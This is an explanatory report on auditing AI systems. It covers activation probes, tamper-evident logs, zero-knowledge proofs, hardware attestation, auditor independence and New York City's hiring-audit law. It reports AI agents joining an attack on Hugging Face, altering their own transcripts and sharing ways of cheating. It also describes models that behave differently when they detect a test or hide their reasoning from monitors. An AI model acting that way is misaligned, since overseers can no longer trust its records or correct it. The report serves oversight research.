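Denamganaï's results on a similar question suggest a different cause. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of this. At least in that experiment, the activations contained the information, and most of it was lost when they were translated into descriptions. An auditor who can state the question in advance and has examples with known answers should probably train a probe. Descriptions are more useful to an auditor who does not yet know what to ask.

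The laboratories have lowered their ambitions accordingly. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team confirmed a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including ways to monitor activations directly. Bazzani and Mossing (the latter at Anthropic) write that auditors commonly use descriptions of activations before a model's release, but that the descriptions are hard to rely on because they often contain false statements. The descriptions are useful as one check among several, but not yet fit to be the main safeguard.

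The need to monitor what happens inside models is growing because auditors of AI agents have relied heavily on models' written reasoning, and newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the same trend from its pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

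For now, an auditor should treat a description of a model's activations as a lead to check. If the description refers to an attempt to avoid detection, the auditor can look in the log for deleted files, or change the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops. An audit report should not include a finding that rests on the description alone. The other kinds of evidence call for the same caution, in varying degrees.

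| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real cases | The size of a gap in practice, within a stated margin | Why the gap exists, or whether it is unfair |
| Paired test | That changing one detail changes the result | That the groups fare equally, since their other answers may differ |
| Simulated users | That a failure can happen | How often it happens in real use, or that no other failures exist |
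| Feature attribution | Which inputs deserve a closer look | What would have changed the decision |
| Interpretable model | The exact rule behind every score | That the rule, the data and the target are right |
| Probe trained on activations | That the activations contain the information it was trained to find | That the model used the information, or that the probe will work on new kinds of case |
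| Activations described in text | Leads that nobody thought to look for | That any particular statement in the description is true |

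## Checking that records and answers shown to auditors are genuine

An audit is of little use if the auditor examines the wrong thing. The model the auditor receives may differ from the one that handles real cases, somebody may have changed the records, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. This isn't always deliberate, since an office may hand over last year's version by mistake.

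Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that customers of a commercial AI service cannot verify that the advertised model answered them, and that only contractual terms deter a provider from using a cheaper one. An auditor who can see a model's internal values can sometimes spot a substituted answer, but the detector that Goyal and colleagues trained for this was far from reliable.

### Random checks

The simplest defence is to pick records at random and compare each one with evidence from elsewhere, such as the applicant's own copy of a letter. If a share q of the records are false, a random sample of n records contains at least one false record with probability

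1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that 1% of the invented benefits office's 20,000 application records are false. A random sample of 300 then includes at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The probability would be almost the same for 2 million records, but it depends heavily on how rare the false ones are. If only 0.1% are false, it drops to 26%.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the probability falls from 95% to 78%, and it takes about 600 records to get back to 95%. If the same person wrote both the record and the only evidence for checking it, there may be no sample large enough.

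The formula also assumes that the auditee cannot influence which records are sampled. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for bank examiners to ensure this. The bank first publishes a short code calculated from its full set of records, which would no longer match if anyone changed a record. The examiner then draws the sample using a number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. The date of the draw must be fixed in advance, because otherwise the examiner might wait for a number that favoured the bank. Uddin and colleagues have not built this part, and used a fixed text instead of a beacon in their experiments. The benefits office and its auditor could get much the same protection by agreeing to use next Saturday's lottery numbers.

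An auditor can often improve the chance of finding a false record by sampling where one would matter most. Staff at the invented office refuse 570 flagged applications a year. If all 200 false records concern these refusals, ten refusals picked at random will include at least one false record about 99% of the time.

Sampling from the log cannot reveal missing entries. To find those, the auditor has to start from another source, for example by picking applicants from the payment system and looking for them in the log.

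### Tamper-evident logs

Random checks will probably miss a change to a single record, such as the one behind a complaint. A tamper-evident log reveals such changes using a cryptographic hash, a short code of fixed length that a computer calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. The American standards body NIST expects an approved hash function to make it infeasible to find a text that produces a given hash, or two texts that produce the same hash.

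In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) introduces free software that keeps such a log. The chain for the refused applicant might look like the one below, which uses invented four-character hashes in place of the 64-character hashes produced by the widely used function SHA-256.

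| Entry | What the hash covers | Original hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version 1 gives a score of 640 | Entry 1 | 7c1e | e48d |
| 2. Caseworker asks for bank statements | Entry 2 and the hash of entry 1 | b390 | 19b6 |
| 3. Caseworker refuses the application | Entry 3 and the hash of entry 2 | 52fa | c07a |

On the day of the refusal, the office sends the latest hash, 52fa, to its auditor. In September somebody changes the score in entry 1 from 640 to 740. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 1 gets e48d, but the log contains 7c1e, so the change is obvious. Someone who controls the whole log could replace all three hashes to make it consistent again, but the last hash would then be c07a, which doesn't match the 52fa that the auditor holds.

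Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested each part of this defence on a log of 10,000 simulated actions by AI agents. They edited the log at ten positions, one at a time. The chain alone revealed nine edits but missed the one to the final entry, because no later entry covered it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 revealed that edit too. They also created an alternative version of the log with its own valid chain, and only the hashes lodged outside exposed it.

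For each entry, the full system typically added 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues stored their hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral body to hold the hashes. The benefits office already has an auditor, so it can email the auditor one line every evening. Someone could still alter a day's entries unnoticed before that evening's email is sent.

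The office also has to delete applicants' answers once it no longer needs them, and after that no one could verify a chain calculated directly from those answers. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep such content in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain. The office could then delete the answers and still check the rest of the log, but whether this satisfies data protection law depends partly on what the remaining entries reveal.

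A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the caseworker recorded "statements inconclusive" without opening the statements, the chain preserves the false reason. It also cannot reveal an action that was never logged, and it gives no assurance about entries written after an intruder takes over the computer.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A supplier that wants to keep its model secret, even from the auditor, can still publish a commitment, which is a code that ties the supplier to that model without revealing it. The supplier cannot later find a different model that matches the code.

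The supplier can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show how the committed model behaves. The proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier's software turns each step of the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate results. The auditor's software then checks combinations of these equations at random points. A false result is extremely unlikely to pass, so the auditor does not have to repeat the calculation or see the model.

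*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to audit language models. The auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range, and the supplier commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test questions after that, so the supplier cannot adjust the model to suit them. The supplier then runs the model on the questions and proves the result. The measure can be a fairness gap, such as the difference between the model's errors on texts from two groups.

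The computing needed for a proof depends on the size of the model and on what the supplier has to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an earlier system, zkLLM, which proves that a model produced a particular answer.

| Source | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Credit model with four inputs, 32,768 applications | About 4 seconds for each of 32 batches | Under 2 seconds in total |
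| Liang and colleagues | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
| Liang and colleagues | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Under half a second |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, using zkLLM | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Liang and colleagues report the newest figures, which are probably also the most optimistic. They timed the main parts of the calculation separately, using artificial numbers, and added up the times instead of running a complete proof. Each figure covers a single text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, a test of 1,000 such texts on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours, and the leading commercial models are far larger. The method also proves results for a copy of the model with rounded weights, which may not behave exactly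 like the original.

A provider could save time by proving only the answers that an auditor picks at random. Wang intends his system for this kind of sampling and for high-stakes decisions that can wait a few minutes, and he rules out live conversation. The system proves each layer of a model separately, so many computers can share the work. He projects that proving one pass through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes if the layers are proved in sequence. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster alternative that takes 12 milliseconds to check, but it reveals the values and weights along a path through the model, which are part of what the supplier wants to hide.

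Proofs for a small scoring model are already quick. If the benefits office had bought its fraud score and the supplier refused to reveal the weights, the supplier could still prove the gap in flag rates without revealing them. With a model as simple as the one Uddin and colleagues used, a proof covering the office's 20,000 applications would take 20 batches, or about 80 seconds. Proofs about how a model treats individuals can be much harder. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), one such method, FairProof, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the network.

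A valid proof can still rest on bad data. In the experiment by Uddin and colleagues, one batch repeatedly failed to finish because of a single mortgage record. The record's loan-to-value ratio was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably because it contained a placeholder code. After they capped extreme values and retrained the model, the measured gap between white and non-white applicants fell from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points. If the first proof had finished, it would have certified the distorted result.

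A proof about the committed model does not show that the supplier uses that model for real cases. To show this, the supplier would also have to prove that a sample of live answers came from it. A model that answers differently when it detects a test can also pass, because the proof covers only its answers to the auditor's questions.

Both kinds of proof depend on cryptography that may not last. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. The systems built by Wang and by Liang and colleagues rely on an older mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, which a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has said publicly whether the newly found weaknesses affect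 the discrete logarithm. An office that expects to rely on a proof for ten years should ask its supplier about these risks.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on hardware instead of a mathematical proof. A processor signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using remote attestation in a public agency whose language model helps score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to them, but an applicant who appeals needs some assurance that the agency followed its own rules.

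The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, instructions and software. It then runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer whose memory the operating system and the cloud company cannot read. When this environment starts, the processor hashes what was loaded into it and signs the result together with a random number from an outside verifier. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hashes with the approved list, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, which shows that the signed result is not an old one.

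For each application, the environment also signs a bundle of evidence. The bundle contains the model's output, a timestamp, and hashes of the applicant's original file, a cleaned-up version of that file, the full model input, and the output. An appeal board can hash the applicant's own copy of the file to check that the agency started from the right document. If someone later changes a score from 62 to 58, the output will no longer match its signed hash.

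The clean-up, which removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, takes place outside the protected environment. The appeal board therefore has to check separately that the agency removed nothing important.

Bicakci claims only that this design can show that the approved model processed a particular input under the approved rules. A biased model or a bad rule would also pass if it had been approved. An agency that keeps its own list of approved hashes could approve anything it liked, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold the list. He has not built the system or measured its speed.

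The verifier also has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Uddin and colleagues cite Foreshadow and Plundervolt, two attacks that broke the protection of Intel's SGX processors. They prefer zero-knowledge proofs for this reason, but accept that protected hardware runs at nearly normal speed and is easier to deploy. Bicakci considers the proofs too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. Attestation therefore seems more practical for large language models at present, but a proof for a small fraud-scoring model takes little enough computation that the office can avoid relying on a chip manufacturer.

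Attestation covers only the cases that go through the protected environment. An agency could process others elsewhere, so every applicant should be entitled to a bundle, and the appeal board should treat a missing bundle as a failure by the agency. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a similar use of attestation for AI agents, in which every action would have to pass through attested recording software. This would make the log harder to bypass, but they have not built such a system.

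### Live decisions and the people who know about them

A model can have a valid cryptographic commitment, run on attested hardware and leave an unaltered log, yet behave differently when it detects a test. The auditor has to compare test results with live decisions to find this.

For the fraud score, the auditor can draw 300 of last month's applications at random, run them through the audited copy, and see whether it flags the same people staff checked. This would also reveal that the office had handed over the wrong version, provided the two versions flag different people.

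The output of a language model is partly random, so the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule in 2 of 1,000 test cases and in 15 of 1,000 live ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the live cases may be harder. The auditor can replay those live cases as tests, giving the agent the same information. If the agent now breaks the rule much less often, something about the test is probably changing its behaviour. This method works only for misconduct that somebody can recognise in the live records.

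A comparison also becomes outdated when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends using automated monitoring between audits and treating an audit's conclusions as expired when their main assumptions no longer hold. At the highest of its four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible and places the best current practice at the lowest level.

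Some of what an auditor needs to know is not in any record. Ojewale and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank has a complete audit trail but must still interview staff to learn why a customer received unsuitable advice. The auditor should choose whom to interview, interview them without their manager present, and ask several people the same factual questions, such as which version was running in March and who can edit the log. If their answers conflict, the auditor knows which records to examine first.

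Interviews can also show whether reviewers examined the material before signing. Cryptography can prove only that a particular person's key signed a review. Uddin and colleagues argue that reviewers who approve models without real scrutiny may be the main cause of failure in American bank oversight.

An employee who knows that a record is false could save the auditor months of work, but may fear dismissal for saying so. The audit contract can let staff contact the auditor directly, exempt those conversations from confidentiality agreements, and forbid retaliation. A promise of anonymity is less useful in a small office. If the analyst was the only person who could have known that somebody had replaced version 1, an anonymous message about it would identify the analyst. The auditor still has to check what the employee says, for example against the hashes kept outside the office, because the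 employee may be mistaken or have a grudge.

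## Choosing an outside auditor and agreeing the terms

If an auditor depended on the goodwill of the hypothetical benefits office, the office could hand over every record and still get a worthless report. Before the audit starts, the two sides must agree on who chooses and pays the auditor, who vouches for the auditor's competence, and what the auditor may see. They must also agree on who may edit the report, who receives it, and what happens if the office refuses to hand something over.

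In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields to draw lessons for auditing algorithms. They warn that an outside audit may be no better than a company's check of itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little about the findings.

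### Who selects and pays

Suppose the office pays its auditor $30,000 a year, and a critical report would lower the auditor's chance of getting the job in each of the next five years from 90% to 40%. The criticism would cost the auditor an expected $75,000, two and a half times the fee for the audit. Paying the same fee whatever the verdict does not remove this pressure, because it comes from the later fees.

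Research suggests that auditors are influenced by who chooses and pays them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to a testing station that fails cars. In a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors to firms at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment alone may not explain the improvement. Raji and colleagues conclude that auditees should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors.

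An auditor that sells other services to the same client causes similar trouble. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Garages with more to sell to their customers were more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits. One study of expert reports on takeovers found no such effect on quality, but the office would still be wise to avoid a firm that hopes to build the office's next fraud score.

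An auditor's familiarity with the client also matters. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence for making companies change auditors is mixed, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the client works. A fraud score is simple enough to learn in days, so the office would lose little by changing auditors every few years. The office probably has no common fund to pay the auditor from, but it could ask its parent ministry to choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance.

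### Who accredits

Every scheme Raji and colleagues surveyed that lets the auditee select and pay its auditor also requires the auditor to be accredited. Auditors' competence varies a lot without shared training. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

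Stricter government licensing has a weaker record. Several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality, and another found that tougher rules for dentists did not improve patients' teeth. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, with a public board to oversee the auditors.

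One proposed model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. Its inspections improved audits partly by driving weaker firms out of the market. An office that cannot find an accredited AI auditor can ask candidates for earlier reports and look for one with findings that must have displeased the client.

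### Access, editing, publication and refusal

Every established scheme in the survey gives auditors some access to confidential information, but the organization being audited can prepare what auditors see. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. The auditor should therefore ask for some files and interviews without notice.

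An auditee needs a chance to correct factual errors in the report, but two sellers of hiring software had more control over their audits than that. HireVue commissioned an audit that covered the documents for just one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue handled all publicity about the results and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading them. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked, and its contract restricted what they could share.

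Raji and colleagues want a register of audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply to see it. Publication does not always improve conduct. One study found that food businesses complied better when inspectors' findings were public, but others found no benefit. The PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms, compromises by keeping certain defects in a firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. The benefits office could send the full report to its ministry and publish the verdict, the scope and a list of anything the auditor did not get to see.

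The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor refuses to open its records. Outsiders who study AI have rarely had the power to penalize a refusal to give access. Researchers at New York University who were studying Facebook's advertising received a letter demanding that they stop, and civil rights groups had to seek access to the same system through a legal settlement. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

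### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, applies similar lessons in a scheme for auditing the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI. The main subject of the audit is the company rather than the model, because a company may guard its public model well while its staff use a riskier one internally. An auditor who saw only the public model could assess it correctly and still misjudge the company.

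The scheme has four levels, and each includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
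| 2. Moderate | Months | Some internal values, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | The internals of every model, training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion, tampered monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
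| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, and inspections at short notice by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level-one auditor might report that three weeks of queries turned up no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level-two auditor could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The paper recommends level one as a minimum for frontier AI and calls for the developers of the most advanced models to move up to level two soon.

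From level three, the paper would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit. Candidates include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and large business customers. Insurers seem promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. The paper does not choose among these options, since few have been tried, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. At every level, it would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. It would also require a break before people move between auditing a company and working for it.

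If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. Otherwise, the company would gain an advantage by withholding its worst records. Independent arbitrators would settle disputes about whether the reason was good.

The two accounting standards that the paper cites as precedents are milder. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and does not conclude that the accounts are false. A sensible rule for AI would limit the inference to the question that the missing evidence would have answered. If the benefits office withheld its training data without a good reason, the auditor could find that it had failed to justify the gap between groups A and B, but not that caseworkers had broken the rules, because the training data would not show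 whether they had.

### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

A level-one audit would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but a start-up could find it unaffordable. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some small companies might abandon a product launch. For comparison, Raji and colleagues cite a study in which listed American companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting law passed after Enron. There is a good case for a cheaper audit when a mistake would do little damage.

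Concerns about secrecy are harder to resolve with money. An auditor that serves several competing companies may unintentionally pass secrets between them. Companies considering a merger handle this risk with "clean teams", whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. An AI company could also split the audit among several firms, but each firm would then see less, and someone would have to check that the parts together cover everything important.

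Qualified auditors are also scarce. The paper estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at the end of 2025, in specialised non-profits and government institutes. Apollo Research, one of the better-known non-profits, had 15 to 20 staff. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could ruin them.

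If every company had to get an audit at once, some auditors would do less thorough work to meet the demand. The paper proposes training academics and letting specialists work under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole report. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, which is a reason to have somebody else check its estimates of cost and capacity.

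### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face tested most of these terms in August 2026. The month before, about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack while working on a hacking exercise. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation.

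They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company discovered that its agents were responsible. The agreement contained seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the exercise itself contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

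OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had just called for investigations of that question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

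The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, and on the last visit supplied a much broader set. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either.

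METR and Redwood took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000, because they could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need about 40 years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their warning that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. The free computing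 gave OpenAI, the company under investigation, more influence than an ordinary fee would have, because OpenAI also supplied the model that did most of the reading.

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

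OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

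These terms were less restrictive than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open model, a confidentiality agreement required METR to submit its whole post to OpenAI for approval.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a controversy over why the investigators had only six days and why OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face. Some critics also said that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI had chosen the investigators, dates and data. It could also cut text from the report, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused to widen the scope.

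The limits on dates looked worse after two researchers searching the open web found in late August that OpenAI agents had used a German programmers' wiki in May to share ways of cheating. OpenAI had known about this for weeks without making it public, according to The Next Web. Nobody had asked METR and Redwood whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, so their report could be accurate and still leave readers unaware of the wiki.

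Part of the investigators' reply is in the report. They praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". They also admitted thinking about future access, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues write that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

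That admission is unusually candid, and it supports the critics' main point. Investigators who want access face the same pressure as an auditor who hopes for next year's fee. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, but they don't prove that the investigators were independent, because they concerned what the agents did. Questions that could have produced a finding against the company's managers, such as whether its safeguards were adequate, were out of scope.

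The critics' conclusion still seems too strong if it means that readers should ignore the report. The investigators had no fee at stake, saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and described their limitations at length. It is better to call their work an outside investigation than an audit, because it did not judge OpenAI against any standard. METR has itself been wary of the word, and wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

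### Terms that would have answered the critics

The following terms combine the lessons from other industries with the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The time limits are only suggestions.

| Matter | August 2026 | Better terms |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | OpenAI approached METR and Redwood | An outside body picks the team, now and after any later incident. OpenAI may object only to a conflict of interest |
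| Payment | No fee, about $400,000 of OpenAI computing | OpenAI pays a fixed sum into a fund before work starts. The fund pays the team and buys computing, including other companies' models |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions and fixed dates | The team sets the questions, including questions about management, and may follow evidence outside the dates |
| Time | Two days, then four more by invitation | Up to three months, with a right to return |
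| Records | OpenAI selected the transcripts, and the main model was unavailable | OpenAI preserves everything from the day it learns of an incident. The team designs the searches, draws its own random sample and can query the model under supervision |
| Editing | OpenAI could cut anything non-public and comment on tone | OpenAI may correct facts and request cuts for security, privacy or trade secrets. An arbitrator rules within ten days, and the report marks every cut |
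| Recipients | OpenAI got a fuller version than the public | OpenAI's board and a regulator get the full report, and the public gets the edited one on the same day |
| Refusal | The team could ask for more data, and OpenAI decided | The report lists each refusal and the reason. An unjustified one counts against OpenAI on the question concerned |

Some of these would have cost OpenAI almost nothing in August, such as listing refusals and confining its comments to matters of fact. Others are expensive. Six days of computing cost about as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for an entire level-one audit, so three months of similar work could cost several million dollars. Keeping a dangerous model available for questioning also creates a risk that someone will steal or misuse it, and OpenAI may have had good reason to lock it away.

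Stricter terms might also have meant no investigation, as METR and Redwood feared, because nothing obliged OpenAI to give them access. Negotiating the terms after the attack would have taken time, and early access was one of the advantages of the informal arrangement.

Companies could avoid both problems by signing such terms before the next incident, when none of them knows which company will need investigating or what the investigators will find. Customers, insurers or a law could require this. An investigator who wrote a harsh report about one company would then have no reason to worry about losing access to the next.

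## What legally required audits have achieved

A law can force an organisation to give auditors access that it could otherwise refuse. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. American crime laboratories test DNA software against a published standard before they use it in criminal cases. All three have produced enough reports for outsiders to judge them by their results.

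### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and they have given the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). They must also post a summary of the audit on their website. But the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so one employer may need an audit for software that another can use without one.

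The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

impact ratio for women = (40/100) ÷ (50/100) = 0.8

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

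The ratio can also look reassuring when a tool turns few people away. Suppose the invented benefits office counted as "selected" everyone its score does not flag. The selection rates would be 88% for group A and 91% for group B, and the ratio 0.97. Dividing the flag rates instead, 9% by 12%, gives 0.75, which would worry a regulator even though the decisions are the same.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

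Nobody can tell from this how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool did not need one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is hiding a bad one, ignoring the law, or not using such a tool at all. Their sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate among other employers may differ.

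Wright and colleagues collected 386 published impact ratios from 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of those had at least one ratio below 0.8. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second a share of audits, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half the reports would contain at least one such ratio.

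Neither figure is a good guide to how fair the tools are, because employers have a reason to hide bad audits. A low ratio can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Not posting an audit costs at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and only if the city acts. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. In their experience, many if not most of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

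Missing data makes even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose that the example above had another 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio 0.67. If it advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they spread these applicants across the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

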